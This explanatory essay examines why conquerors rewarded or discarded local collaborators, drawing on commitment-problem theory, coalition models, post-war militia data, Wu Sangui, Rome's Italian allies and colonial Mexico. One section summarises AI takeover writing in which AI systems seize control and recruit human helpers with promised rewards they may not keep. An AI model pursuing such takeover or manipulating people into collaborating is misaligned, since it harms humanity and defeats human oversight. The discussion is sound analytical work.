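# What predicted whether collaborators with a conqueror were rewarded or discarded

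## The promise, the victory and the decision to pay

Conquerors and contenders for power have often won with the help of people who already lived where they wanted to rule. A city opened its gates, a subject people lent its warriors, or a disaffected prince supplied guides and a claim to lawful rule. In return, the newcomer promised land, office, autonomy or protection. Some helpers got what they were promised and passed it on to their heirs, while others lost it within a few years. Here, a *collaborator* is any person or group that knowingly helps an outside or rising power win control over its own society or region. The word implies no blame, and *ally* means the same thing. The *victor* is the power that wins with this help and then has to decide whether to keep its promises.

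Allies nearly always provide troops, information or legitimacy before they receive any reward. The conqueror often could not reward them sooner even if it wanted to, because the land and offices it has promised belong to someone else until it wins. By the time it can keep its promise, the allies have already given their help, and it has lost its most pressing reason to reward them.

### Why a sincere promise is not enough

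Niccolò Machiavelli described the result in the third chapter of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He argued that a new prince cannot keep the friends who put him in power, because he cannot satisfy them as they expected, and cannot easily act against them, because he feels bound to them. His example was Milan, which Louis XII of France took in 1499 and lost almost at once, when the people who had opened the gates to him realized they would not get the benefits they had hoped for.

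Machiavelli also thought that a prudent victor would withhold some rewards. The Aetolians had brought Rome into Greece, and Rome stayed on friendly terms with them and with the Achaeans, yet never allowed either to grow stronger. He closed the chapter with a general rule that "he who is the cause of another becoming powerful is ruined", because the newly powerful distrust the cunning or force that raised them. He drew this rule from the mistakes of France, a great power that had harmed itself by strengthening the papacy and Spain, and not from the fate of small local helpers. His advice about small helpers was nearly the opposite. He thought Louis should have protected the minor Italian states that flocked to him, because they were weak and frightened and would always have had to stand by him. Machiavelli therefore expected a wise victor to keep weak allies while preventing strong ones from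 gaining power.

Thomas Hobbes gave the reason more generally in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He distinguished a sale for ready money, where both sides deliver at once, from a covenant, where one side delivers first and has to trust the other. Where no common power can compel performance, "he that performeth first has no assurance the other will perform after". Hobbes thought only two things in human nature might make a person keep such a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thought the pride too rare to rely on. As for fear of other people, he observed that outside civil society nobody knows who is stronger until they have fought. Hobbes did not spell out what this means for an ally, but a victor that has watched its ally fight can judge better than before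 the war how much trouble that ally could cause if angered.

Political scientists now call this a *commitment problem*. James Fearon defined it for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides can see a bargain they would prefer to war, but they cannot reach it because at least one of them would later have an incentive to renege and no authority exists to enforce the deal. The bargain can fail even if neither side lies, has a change of heart or misunderstands the other's motives. A victor's promise may therefore be worth little even if the victor means it when making it and the ally judges the victor's character correctly.

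Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because someone who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. They do not help the gunslingers, however long the future is, because the one who gets cheated may be dead. Similarly, an ally can retaliate later if the victor can only shortchange it, but not if the victor can destroy it.

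He also expressed this as a formula. Let *p_f* be one side's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p_s* its chance if the other side strikes first, and *c_A* and *c_B* the costs of fighting to each side, measured as shares of the prize. If *p_f − p_s* is greater than *c_A + c_B*, there is no division of the prize that both sides would keep to. For example, if the chances are 0.8 and 0.3 and fighting costs each side 0.1, the gap of 0.5 exceeds the total cost of 0.2, so no division is safe. If fighting instead costs each side 0.3, the total is 0.6 and some divisions hold. Fearon doubted that the extreme case was common, and thought the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable deals than eliminates it. He was also writing about states in dispute, which differ somewhat from partners dividing a conquest.

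Fotini Christia (2012), in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, extended the argument to allies. She studied wars with many armed parties, including those in Afghanistan and Bosnia, and argued that groups try to side with the likely winner if they have a credible guarantee that it will not strip them of power afterwards. Because such guarantees are scarce, a weaker partner will often desert a winning coalition and prolong the war to avoid being the junior member when it ends. In *A Theory of Warring Group Alliances and Fractionalization in Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), the chapter that sets out the theory, Christia concluded that neither the history between two groups nor a group's record of trustworthiness had any meaningful effect on how severe this problem was. That finding comes from civil wars in near-anarchy and may not apply to an empire with courts and archives.

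Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, counted 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815 and found that in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. This is only loosely relevant to collaborators, because the coalition members were states and the count covers only open war. It would not include cases where a victor dropped a local ally too weak to resist.

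Some allies accept such a bargain because they misjudge it, as Machiavelli thought the Milanese had. Others may expect to be cheated and accept because the alternative is worse. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) modelled three agents who share the spoils of office according to their power and can attack one another alone or in pairs. They found that two agents may combine even when both foresee that they will turn on each other after a success.

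### What counts as reward

A collaborator counts here as *rewarded* if, at a stated date, it had received and kept most of what the victor promised, or if it was clearly better off than comparable groups that had not helped. It counts as *discarded* if it lost the promised benefits, or if the victor disarmed it without compensation, abandoned it to its enemies or destroyed it. These outcomes count whether they resulted from intent or neglect. The same test applies to treatment by a *patron*, meaning a power that sponsors a collaborator, whether or not that power wins. Many cases will not fit clearly under either label, and three choices can change how they are classified.

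Whether an ally counts as rewarded or discarded can depend on the date chosen. Venice invited Louis XII into Italy in the hope of taking part of Lombardy, and by Machiavelli's account it secured two towns. In 1509 Louis turned on Venice and stripped it of much of its mainland territory. Venice would therefore be coded as rewarded as of 1500 but discarded as of 1510. Choosing the latest possible date does not solve this, because every privilege lapses eventually, so every ally would look discarded whether or not the promise was kept. It seems better to code each outcome twice, once within the lifetimes of those who made the bargain and once some generations later, and to report both results.

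Another choice is whose fortunes to follow. Leaders usually strike the deal, and a victor may find it cheap to give a chief a title and a pension while his followers lose their land. The allied group may also not stay united. In the wars Christia studied, an average of 46 percent of the original warring parties went through an internal split or takeover. A faction that breaks away and joins the winner may prosper even if the war ruins the rest of its group.

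The last is the yardstick used to judge how the ally was treated. Imagine a town whose new overlord promised it freedom from tribute and then charged it half the normal rate, while neighbouring towns that resisted paid in full and lost their fields. The overlord broke its promise, but the town still did better than its neighbours. Under the definition above, an ally counts as rewarded if either comparison is favourable. This favours victors, so a coded table should show which comparison each case relies on.

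### A ledger for the victor's decision

It helps to have one place to put the various reasons a victor might have for paying or not paying. The following inequality is a bookkeeping device made up for this reference. It comes from none of the works cited, and nobody has estimated it. The victor keeps paying as long as

**U + F + R + H ≥ C + T**

On the left are the reasons to pay:

- **U** is the value of the ally's future service, for instance in collecting taxes or fighting the next war.
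- **F** is the expected cost of fighting the ally if the victor drops it.
- **R** is what the victor would lose if other potential partners saw the betrayal and stayed away.
- **H** is whatever value the victor places on keeping its word, or on the ally itself. Hobbes's pride belongs here.

On the right are the reasons to stop:

- **C** is the cost of the reward.
- **T** is the danger of leaving the ally strong, which was Rome's worry about the Achaeans.

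All six are the victor's own estimates at the moment of decision, and they can be wrong.

A victor still in the middle of its campaigns might have U = 4, F = 3, R = 2, H = 0, C = 5 and T = 2. The left side is 9 and the right side is 7, so the victor keeps its promise even without goodwill. Some years later, its own officials can do the ally's work and few others are left to recruit, so U and R each fall to 1. The left side is now 5 and the right side is still 7, so the victor breaks the promise. The ally has done nothing wrong, is as well armed as before and asks for nothing more. The victor would now keep the promise only if H were at least 2.

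Rearranging the terms gives the largest reward that the victor will go on paying, U + F + R + H − T, which is 7 in the first period and 3 in the second. By the second period, a reward costing 5 is no longer safe, but one costing 3 would be. So we should expect many victors to reduce a reward before they abolish it, and many allies to end up with less than they were promised but more than nothing, which is where the choice of yardstick matters most.

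A bigger army makes an ally harder to fight and more dangerous to leave alone. This raises both F and T, so the army protects the ally only if F rises faster. Machiavelli evidently expected T to rise faster. Rewarding an ally with land or office can also raise both, since the reward may itself make the ally more formidable.

Because the model has six free numbers, anyone can use it to explain any outcome after the event by deciding that H must have been high or T low. It is useful only where a change was visible before the victor decided, such as the arrival of salaried officials or the defeat of the last rival, and where we can check whether treatment of the ally then changed in the expected direction. The model also treats the victor as a single decision-maker, although a king, his governors and his settlers may each count different gains and losses.

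### Why people now ask this about AI

Writers on AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize control from humans, have begun to cite conquests of this kind. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that small Spanish and Portuguese forces beat far larger powers without an overwhelming technological lead, partly through skilled diplomacy. By his figures, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 indigenous allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. He warned that he was no historian, and his claim that the Spanish betrayed these allies in breach of treaties is open to dispute. A commenter on his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, replied that the Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside Cortés, enjoyed favoured status. Others have described what an AI might offer its collaborators. Holden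 Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists, among the ways AIs could recruit human helpers, a genuine promise to treat them better once in charge. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman's account of a takeover included technology and other advantages for countries that collaborate. Some people may come to expect such rewards, although there are arguments that an AI would not keep its side. As with the historical bargain, no third party could enforce the terms. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) calls this condition between humans and a misaligned superintelligence "statelessness", and argues that how the AI treated people would depend on the incentives it faced.

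## Independent armed strength: protection and threat

An ally's army both protects and endangers the ally, because it raises F, the victor's expected losses in a fight, and T, the danger of leaving the ally strong. Which effect is greater seems to depend partly on how strong everyone else is and on whether the ally's soldiers would follow it against the victor.

*Independent armed strength* means forces that the ally commands and that the victor cannot disband by stopping their pay or supplies. A conqueror who recruits and pays ten thousand local soldiers can dismiss them. A local lord may bring only two thousand, but if they would fight for him without pay, the conqueror has to take his strength into account. Few records show who paid whom in enough detail to separate these cases, so most studies use rougher measures.

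### Why the strongest partner may be the first to go

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, asked which coalitions survive when partners can turn on one another. In their model, each partner's power is fixed and known to all, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Under majority rule, a group with more than half of the coalition's total power can expel the rest without loss. The remaining partners can then do the same to one another. Partners cannot make binding promises about what they will do after an expulsion, and an expelled partner never returns. Those left at the end divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each partner wants to be among them and would rather share with weak partners than with strong ones.

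In this model, a coalition lasts only if no group inside it could expel the others and then last by itself. Many groups are strong enough to carry out a purge but would break up immediately afterward. Members who foresee being expelled next refuse to take part, so such groups pose no danger.

A coalition of one lasts because the ruler has nobody left to expel. A coalition of two lasts only if the partners are exactly equal. Otherwise, the stronger has more than half of the total strength and expels the weaker. If two unequal members of a trio expelled the third, their own coalition would soon end the same way, so the trio holds together as long as no member is stronger than the other two combined.

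Partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 pass this test. The partners with 4 and 5 could throw out the one with 3, but the partner with 5 would then throw out the one with 4. The partner with 4 foresees this and refuses. The same reasoning rules out the other two pairs. So the weakest partner is safe, even though it would lose to either of the others one-on-one.

Suppose that a fourth partner joins, with a power of 10. The total is now 22, so a group needs more than 11 to expel anyone. The original three have 12 between them and already know that they can live together. If two of them sided with the newcomer, it would be stronger than both combined, since even 4 and 5 make only 9, and it would expel them next. The original three therefore do best to expel the newcomer, the strongest partner, at once.

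If four partners have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest survives. The three weaker partners hold 13 of the total 23, which is enough to expel it. But the partners with 2 and 4 will not join in, because the partner with 7 would then outweigh their combined 6. Instead, the partners with 4, 7 and 10 expel the partner with 2. They can form a lasting trio because the strongest has less power than the other two combined, 10 against 11. The partner with 7 would gain nothing by keeping the partner with 2 instead of the partner with 4, because the strongest would then face a combined power of only 9 and could rule alone.

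If four partners have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 13, the strongest is stronger than the other three combined, who have 12. It can expel them all without an ally, whatever they did to help it win.

Applying the same rule to any fourth partner who joins the trio of 3, 4 and 5 gives these results, leaving aside exact ties:

| Power of the fourth partner | Who is expelled |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The fourth partner |
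| Between 1 and 5 | The partner with 5 |
| Between 5 and 12 | The fourth partner |
| Above 12 | Everyone except the fourth partner |

A newcomer with a power of only 2 brings down the partner with 5, who was safe until then. Extra strength between 5 and 12 doesn't help the newcomer. A newcomer with 10 would do better to give up more than half of its forces, since it would keep its place with 4.5. It would have to disarm visibly and permanently, because a promise to disarm later would be no more reliable than any other promise in this model.

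Making expulsion harder does not always protect weak partners. Suppose a purge requires more than 60 percent of the total power. The partners with 4 and 5 can now last as a pair, because the stronger has only 56 percent of their combined power. Neither has to fear the other, so they expel the partner with 3, whom simple majority rule had protected.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The majority loses nothing by fighting and everyone else has no chance of winning, so F jumps from zero to a prohibitive level at the halfway mark. Partners are useful only for the strength they add in the next purge. Everyone knows everyone else's strength, which Hobbes thought people learned only by fighting. It would be rash to predict any actual ally's fate from these results. But the model does show that an ally's safety can depend on its strength relative to everyone else's, and that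 there is no general reason to expect more arms to make it safer.

The danger of strong subordinates may also affect how rulers staff their governments. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictators who try to stay in power, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list the breakdown of the ruler's own support coalition among the threats. They argue that dictators often give loyalists jobs that call for competence because they want to stay in power. Such a ruler accepts worse service, a lower U, to reduce T.

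### Militias that fought for the winner

*Security Consolidation in the Aftermath of Civil War* (Bolte, Joo and Mukherjee, 2021) provides data for testing this on real allies. It covers 132 militias from 96 civil conflicts that ended between 1989 and 2014 in 49 countries, and records what happened to the militias afterwards. It includes any armed non-state group that had fought for the side in power after the war and was still active in the war's last year. Some had helped a government survive, while others had helped rebels overthrow one. Many of the conflicts were small, since the threshold for inclusion was 25 battle deaths in a year.

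The new rulers took 24 of the 132 militias into the army or other security forces and disbanded or cut ties with another 55. The remaining 53 were still active when the data ended in 2014, or dropped out of the data because another war began. The militias that ended survived for an average of about four years after the war.

Bolte and colleagues classify 55 of the 132 militias, or 42 percent, as "disintegrated", a category that covers any militia whose members mostly demobilized as well as any that the government disowned or attacked. A village patrol whose members were glad to go home counts the same as a militia that the army hunted down. In most of these cases, the government oversaw a formal demobilization, so the 42 percent is not a rate of betrayal. The data also do not record what anyone had promised. Some of the 24 absorbed militias may have received less than they expected, and some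 of the 53 survivors may have received nothing.

#### Ethnic difference

The clearest predictor of disbandment was a difference in ethnicity or religion between the militia and the new ruling group. When they differed, the rulers were about three times as likely to disband or cut off the militia in a given year. The result held when Bolte and colleagues controlled for regime type, national income, war intensity and whether a peace agreement called for demobilization. Ethnic difference had no significant effect on whether a militia joined the army.

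They explain the result as a commitment problem. Once the common enemy has gone, the rulers cannot tell what an ethnically distinct militia will do with its weapons, and the militia cannot convincingly promise to behave. The militia expects the rulers to turn on it and prepares for that, which makes it look more dangerous. It also has few friends inside the government to argue for it. The rulers have less reason to worry about a militia from their own group, even a large and well-organized one. If this is right, the same number of guns adds less to T when the victor trusts the people holding them.

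Another possible explanation comes partly from the paper itself. Governments often raise militias from other ethnic groups for an emergency, to gather intelligence or hold a district that the regular army cannot. Some of these militias may have been temporary from the start, so disbanding them may have broken no promise. The result is also somewhat at odds with Christia's finding that neither past relations nor a record of trustworthiness did much to ease the commitment problem between warring groups. The difference may be that her groups were choosing partners during the war, while a government that has already won is freer to act on its suspicions.

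#### The victor's army and the militia's standing

The main predictor of absorption into the state's army was the size of that army. Bolte and colleagues found that absorption was very unlikely where the army was small or very large, and most likely at an estimated size of roughly 25,000.

Weak and strong armies may both be less likely than middling ones to absorb militias, but for different reasons. A weak army often cannot pay or control new recruits, so militias have little reason to accept even a sincere offer to join. In the Central African Republic, militias expected little from joining the armed forces and went on looting instead. A strong army does not need the extra men, and its officers tend to look down on them. Senior officers in Pakistan and Nigeria have resisted taking in auxiliary forces for this reason. A government with a strong army may also feel able to leave a militia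 armed outside it, confident that it could defeat the militia later if necessary. An army of middling strength has room and money for recruits but is less sure of winning such a fight.

This finding is about the victor's strength and is not evidence about the ally's. But it suggests why the two need to be considered together, since an ally's army that threatens a weak government may pose little danger to a strong one.

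Rebels who took power were more likely than governments that had survived a war to absorb their allied militias, and also more likely to disband them. They were less likely to leave them as they were. This makes sense if a new regime has to rebuild the army it has just defeated. Its allies can supply soldiers, but it must soon settle the shape of the new forces. The researchers found that many of the disbanded militias had preferred demobilization to army life, while others had fallen out with the new rulers over the division of power.

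The closest thing to a measure of a militia's strength is whether it was semi-official, meaning that the government openly acknowledged it. Governments were less likely to disband semi-official militias than informal ones. They may also have been more likely to absorb them, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two models that included the variable. Semi-official militias tend to be larger and better organized, so their strength may have protected them. But governments often use informal militias for atrocities and may want to get rid of them afterwards, which would produce the same pattern even if strength made no difference.

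Bolte and colleagues do not settle whether armed strength protects a militia or endangers it. They note that a stronger militia is harder to suppress but also gives rulers more reason to dismantle it. Elsewhere they suggest that strong paramilitary groups may have the leverage to secure places in the army. These opposing effects are F and T, and the data do not separate them.

#### What survival and integration are worth

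A militia can also survive because its weapons are useful to the ruler. In the conference paper *The post-war survival of victorious militias*, Joo used data on the same period and found that militias lasted longest where a closed autocracy had held power before the war and won it. Democratic victors quickly cut their ties to militias. Joo argues that autocrats keep militias to guard against coups and new rebellions. If so, a militia survives partly because it counterbalances the regular army, and it would be at risk if the ruler stopped fearing his generals.

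A place in the official forces may not end the danger either. Koren and Mukherjee (2022), in *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal*, studied 160 pro-government groups in 144 post-war settings and found that war was more likely to return where the government had taken such groups into its security forces. Their model predicts renewed conflict by the twelfth year in 94 percent of those cases, against 45 percent of the others. The abstract describes the gap as a 45 percent higher risk, which does not match these figures. Bringing the groups into politics, for instance as legal parties, was associated with a lower risk, but not to a statistically significant degree in the main models.

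They think that integration gives an allied group better weapons and official standing without changing its loyalties. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some militias joined the army and then deserted because they believed others were getting better treatment. Many of the men who stayed kept obeying their old commanders. A victor that has seen this happen has reason to think that an armed ally can remain a serious threat after being rewarded.

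I would not rely on the size of the effect. Governments may be most likely to absorb their allies where they already expect more fighting, and the renewed war may have nothing to do with the ally. When Koren and Mukherjee split the cases by how the war had ended, they called the resulting estimates unrealistically large. The security effect also disappeared after rebel victories.

### Commanders and their men in Georgia and Tajikistan

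None of these datasets measures how much damage a militia could do if the government dropped it, but interviews get somewhat closer. For *Exiting Anarchy*, a draft study, Driscoll (2007) interviewed 119 people who had fought in the civil wars in Georgia and Tajikistan after the Soviet Union broke up, and 43 who had joined militias once the worst fighting was over. They were not a random sample, and most were recalling events from more than a decade earlier. But they had followed the division of spoils closely because their own jobs depended on it.

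In Georgia and Tajikistan, militias put a president in office and expected to control him. The Georgian militia leaders Jaba Ioseliani and Tengiz Kitovani overthrew an elected president and invited Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister, to return from Moscow. In Tajikistan, a coalition called the Popular Front captured the capital, Dushanbe, in December 1992 and installed Emomali Rakhmonov. Commanders became ministers or deputy ministers, and their followers put on police uniforms.

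The militias then grew, although the main fighting had ended. Commanders expected the government to share out posts roughly in proportion to the number of men each could put on the street, and to give the best ones to those who could credibly threaten to remove the president. Driscoll calls the militias of this period "a form of political insurance". One Georgian told him that he had sold a family horse, taken his hunting rifle and set off for Tbilisi. His brother had said he was sure of a job in a special police unit if his group was strong enough to get noticed.

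The evidence so far supports the view that arms secure rewards. But every commander could see this, and each one who joined the coalition made the others less secure. They began to fight over places in it, partly to frighten off newcomers. Because the coalition that had won the war was larger than the one needed to rule, some members would have to leave.

Shevardnadze had meanwhile promoted several of Ioseliani's lieutenants within the Interior Ministry. After surviving a car bomb in August 1995, he blamed Ioseliani, among others, and moved against him. The lieutenants were among the first to change sides, since they had jobs to lose. In Tajikistan, two of the most powerful Popular Front commanders killed each other in a quarrel in March 1993, and Rakhmonov won over enough of the rest to stay in office. Militias from his home region of Kulob kept control of the government at the expense of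 their Popular Front allies from Khojand and Hissar.

Luck mattered here, since Shevardnadze might have died in the explosion, but there was also a method. *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (Driscoll 2012) develops a formal model in which a civilian ruler first draws warlords into the state with promises of future wealth and then sets them against one another. An army counts towards F only while it follows its commander, and his officers may not follow him if they earn more from the government than he can offer. Eurasianet reported Driscoll's conclusion that most militias in the two countries never demobilized and that the state gradually absorbed them. The followers could therefore count as rewarded even when their leader counts as discarded.

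Both governments passed amnesties, and Driscoll thinks both took care to let defeated commanders leave politics without fear of revenge. A long-serving United Nations employee told him that Rakhmonov would warn a man once or twice and then wait, sometimes for years. A safe exit makes an ally less likely to fight to the end, which lowers F for the victor.

The Tajik commander Mahmud Khudoiberdiev helped to install Rakhmonov in 1992 and then ran the southern district of Kurgan-Tyube largely independently. According to Driscoll (2009), he led a revolt in 1995–96 and emerged as a first deputy in the Presidential Guard, then revolted again in 1997 and lost. Driscoll takes this contrast as a sign that the ruling coalition was very open to blackmail by its own members until the general peace agreement of 1997. His willingness to fight had earned Khudoiberdiev a promotion while the government was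 still at war, but it did not protect him for long. The Bolsheviks moved even faster against Nestor Makhno's anarchist army in Ukraine, attacking it in 1920 within weeks of a joint victory.

After the 1997 accords, Rakhmonov's government had more freedom to act. According to the Central Asia Program (2015), it began marginalizing and neutralizing potential threats, starting with commanders who had rejected the settlement.

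### Wu Sangui and the Three Feudatories

Wu Sangui kept a large army and a large reward for much longer. In 1644 he commanded Ming dynasty troops near Shanhai Pass, where the Great Wall meets the sea. Rebels under Li Zicheng had taken Beijing, and the emperor had killed himself. Wu's army stood between the rebels and the Manchus, whose Qing dynasty ruled the lands to the northeast. He sided with the Manchus and helped them defeat Li, which opened the way to Beijing.

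The Qing made Wu Sangui a prince. He spent much of the next two decades fighting for them across western and southwestern China, and in 1662 he had the last serious Ming claimant strangled. By then he governed Yunnan, in the far southwest, with his own army and officials, and had great influence in neighbouring Guizhou. His son married a Manchu princess and lived in Beijing, where he served as a hostage. Two other Chinese generals who had gone over to the Qing held similar domains in Guangdong and Fujian, and historians call the three the Three Feudatories. The court paid heavily to support their armies.

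By any reasonable test, the Qing had rewarded Wu as of 1670. His army had helped him win the reward and may have helped him keep it, since the court went on paying for eleven years after the last Ming claimant died. But fear of Wu may not explain why the court waited to discard him, because for most of that time the Kangxi emperor was a child or very young, and the regents had quarrels of their own.

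In 1673 Shang Kexi, the feudatory in Guangdong, asked to retire to the northeast and leave his domain to his son. The court let him retire but refused the inheritance and moved to abolish the domain. Wu and the third feudatory then offered to give up their domains, probably expecting a refusal. Several advisers warned the nineteen-year-old emperor not to accept Wu's offer, but he did. According to later accounts, he reasoned that Wu would rebel whether or not the court removed him, so it was better to act first.

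If the emperor did reason like that, he was reasoning like Fearon's gunslingers. Wu could not prove that he, his son or his grandson would stay peaceful. The court could not assure Wu that he would be safe once he had left his soldiers and moved to land of its choosing. It offered him resettlement, a much smaller loss than death, but accepting meant giving up his army, his only means of objecting if the court later took more.

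Wu rebelled at the end of 1673. The feudatory in Fujian joined him the next year, and Shang Kexi's son followed in 1676. At the revolt's height, the Qing lost control of much of southern China. Wu declared himself emperor in 1678 and died within months. His grandson held out in Yunnan until 1681. The Qing executed Wu's son in Beijing. The other two feudatories had surrendered and returned to Qing service midway through the war, but the court executed one and ordered the other to kill himself.

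The court had badly underestimated F, since the war lasted eight years and might have ended the dynasty, but this did not save Wu's family. Before Wu used his army, it gave the court reason both to be cautious and to want him gone. Once he had used it, the court had seen the danger and had little reason to spare anyone who might rebel again. On the two-date coding, the Qing rewarded Wu within his lifetime and had discarded his line by 1681, although Wu began the fighting.

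### Rome's Italian allies

The Italian allies also went to war with Rome, the power they had served, and lost most of the important battles. Yet within a few years, Italians across the peninsula had the Roman citizenship they had earlier requested without success.

By the second century BCE, Rome had separate treaties with most of Italy's communities. These allies paid no regular tribute but supplied soldiers, usually at least half of a Roman army. Each community raised and paid its own contingent, so Rome could not disarm the allies by stopping their wages. They are an imperfect example of collaborators, because Rome had conquered many of them first and much of what they helped it win lay overseas. Their treaties also did not promise citizenship. The allies complained that they shared the fighting but received a shrinking part of the gains. The historian Livy describes a triumph in 177 BCE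 at which the allied soldiers received half as much money as the Romans and followed the general's chariot in silence.

Proposals to extend citizenship failed in 125 and 122 BCE. Fregellae, a town with special Latin rights, revolted alone in 125, and Rome destroyed it. In 91 the tribune Marcus Livius Drusus proposed extending citizenship again, and an assassin killed him. The people of Asculum then murdered a Roman magistrate and the other Romans in the town, and a large group of allies, mainly in central and southern Italy, revolted together. They set up a common capital and struck their own coins, some of which show a bull, the emblem of Italy, goring the Roman wolf.

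The allies had armed forces throughout, but for more than thirty years these won them nothing on citizenship. One reason is probably that no single community could threaten Rome, as Fregellae had found, and the treaties tied each community to Rome and not to the others. Rome could treat the allies' total strength as its own. In the coalition model, a hundred small partners who cannot act together do not count as one large partner. When the allies combined, they became a real threat, and F rose sharply although they had few more soldiers than the year before.

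In 90 BCE, after heavy losses that included a consul, the Romans passed a law offering citizenship to the allied communities that had stayed loyal. It probably also covered some that quickly laid down their arms. Rome made further concessions in 89, then defeated most of those still fighting. At first the new citizens voted in only a few of the Roman assembly's tribes, which limited their influence, but within several years they had places in all of them. The number of adult male citizens in the census rose from about 394,000 in 115 BCE to about 910,000 in 70–69 BCE, and the Italians accounted for much of the increase.

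Using force seems to have benefited the Italians as a whole, but the first to benefit were communities that had not fought, and they owed their reward to the ones that had. Rome sacked Asculum, one of the communities that fought. The Samnites, who held out longest, backed the losing side in the civil war that followed, and in 82 BCE the victorious general Sulla had thousands of prisoners killed, many of them Samnites. An ally deciding whether to take up arms would have had to consider whether the rewards were likely to go to itself or to others.

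The rebels' aims are also uncertain. Most surviving accounts are by later writers who knew how the war had ended. Henrik Mouritsen, in *Italian Unification* (1998), argued that these writers had inferred the war's causes from its settlement, and that many rebels had wanted to be free of Rome. If he is right, some rebels were rewarded with a status they had fought to escape, and the case is weaker evidence that allies can get what they ask for by force.

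Granting citizenship let Rome reward the Italians and reduce the danger from independent allied armies at the same time, because the new citizens served in its legions and the separate allied contingents disappeared. Wu's domain gave the Qing no such advantage. To go on rewarding Wu, the court had to support the army it feared, which kept T high. As citizens, however, the Italians could no longer threaten to leave the alliance, and afterwards they had to rely on their votes and on Roman law.

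## Continuing usefulness: administration, taxes, soldiers and labour

A victor with nothing to fear from an ally may still keep it because the ally does useful work. New rulers usually have few officials of their own, and those officials tend not to know who owns which field, which villages can pay or who is planning a revolt. The rulers therefore govern through *intermediaries*, local people or groups who collect taxes, raise recruits and keep order in return for a share of the proceeds. Governing through existing local rulers is called *indirect rule*. Under *direct rule*, the victor governs through its own salaried officials, whom it can dismiss.

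An intermediary's position depends on the cost of a substitute, which may be another local group or the victor's own staff. Suppose a local lord who knows his district well collects 90 a year in tax and keeps 30, so the ruler gets 60. Officials from the capital would collect only 70 and cost 25 in salaries, leaving the ruler 45. The ruler keeps the lord, and would do so even if the lord took as much as 45. Twenty years later, the officials have a census and speak the language, so they can collect 90 at the same cost and leave the ruler 65. The lord still collects as much as before, but he is now safe only if he keeps no more than 25.

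The ruler may still hesitate to replace the lord with officials, because the lord might fight and order might break down while the officials settle in. If the change costs 40 and brings in an extra 5 a year, it takes eight years to pay for itself. An ally who has become less useful can therefore stay in place for some time.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on this dependence. In a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, he argued that collaboration explained both how a handful of European officials had managed large societies in Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded the Europeans to leave.

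Robinson thought that collaboration depended on two bargains holding at once. An intermediary had to deliver enough trade, tax or order to satisfy the Europeans, and had to keep enough authority at home to go on delivering it. If the Europeans demanded too much, a chief or minister lost that authority and soon became useless to them. So even a much stronger victor had a reason to leave its ally some wealth and power.

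He used this to explain why colonial rule began. For much of the nineteenth century, Europeans traded and exerted influence through local rulers who remained formally independent. Robinson argued that Europeans often took over because these arrangements had broken down, frequently because of European demands. The usual example is Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882 after foreign debt and a nationalist movement had undermined the ruler the Europeans had worked through.

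The colonial government still needed intermediaries after conquest, but it could now choose among them by granting offices, contracts and honours. Those it passed over had a reason to oppose it. On this theory, colonial rule ended when nationalists won over so many intermediaries that the government could no longer run the country through the rest.

In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues call Robinson's thesis something of a truism, though one that most earlier historians had ignored. They object to his focus on elites and his sharp division between colonizers and colonized. They also trace decolonization partly to the late nineteenth century, when colonial states replaced many chiefs with bureaucracies and lost touch with their subjects as a result. Officials may collect taxes as well as a chief did but lack his knowledge and standing, and the conqueror may discover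 this only after removing him.

A greater difficulty is that if an intermediary such as a chief kept his post, a historian can always conclude that the colonial government found him useful. A better test would use an event that made intermediaries less useful for reasons largely unrelated to their conduct, and epidemics in colonial Mexico come fairly close.

### How the Crown replaced the encomenderos

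When the Aztec capital fell in 1521, the Spanish Crown gained a claim to a vast territory but had almost no staff there. It granted the conquistadors *encomiendas*, which let each holder, or *encomendero*, take tribute and labour from the Indigenous people of an area. In return, the encomendero had to defend the area, collect taxes and convert the population to Christianity. Encomenderos fit the definition of collaborators poorly, since most had come from Spain as conquerors. But they had helped the Crown win land it could not have taken alone, and the Crown then had to decide whether to keep rewarding them.

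The Spanish Crown had doubts about the grants almost at once, and issued its first decrees limiting encomendero rights in 1523. The New Laws of 1542 went much further and would have ended each grant when its holder died. Encomenderos in Peru rebelled, overthrew the colonial government and killed the viceroy, and Charles I conceded the main points. A royal army defeated and executed the rebels' leader, Gonzalo Pizarro, in 1548, but encomenderos as a group kept their grants for the time being.

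Disease then did much to weaken the encomenderos, which the New Laws had failed to do. Within a century of the conquest, the Indigenous population of central Mexico had fallen by around 90 percent. Garfias and Sellars (2017), in *From Conquest to Centralization*, argue that this decline weakened the encomenderos in two ways. The survivors were less able to revolt, so the Crown had less need of a local strongman to control them. With fewer people paying tribute, an encomendero also had less to defend and less money to raise an army. In the ledger's terms, U and F fell together. The Crown increasingly replaced encomenderos with *corregidores*, salaried officials who answered to the royal government.

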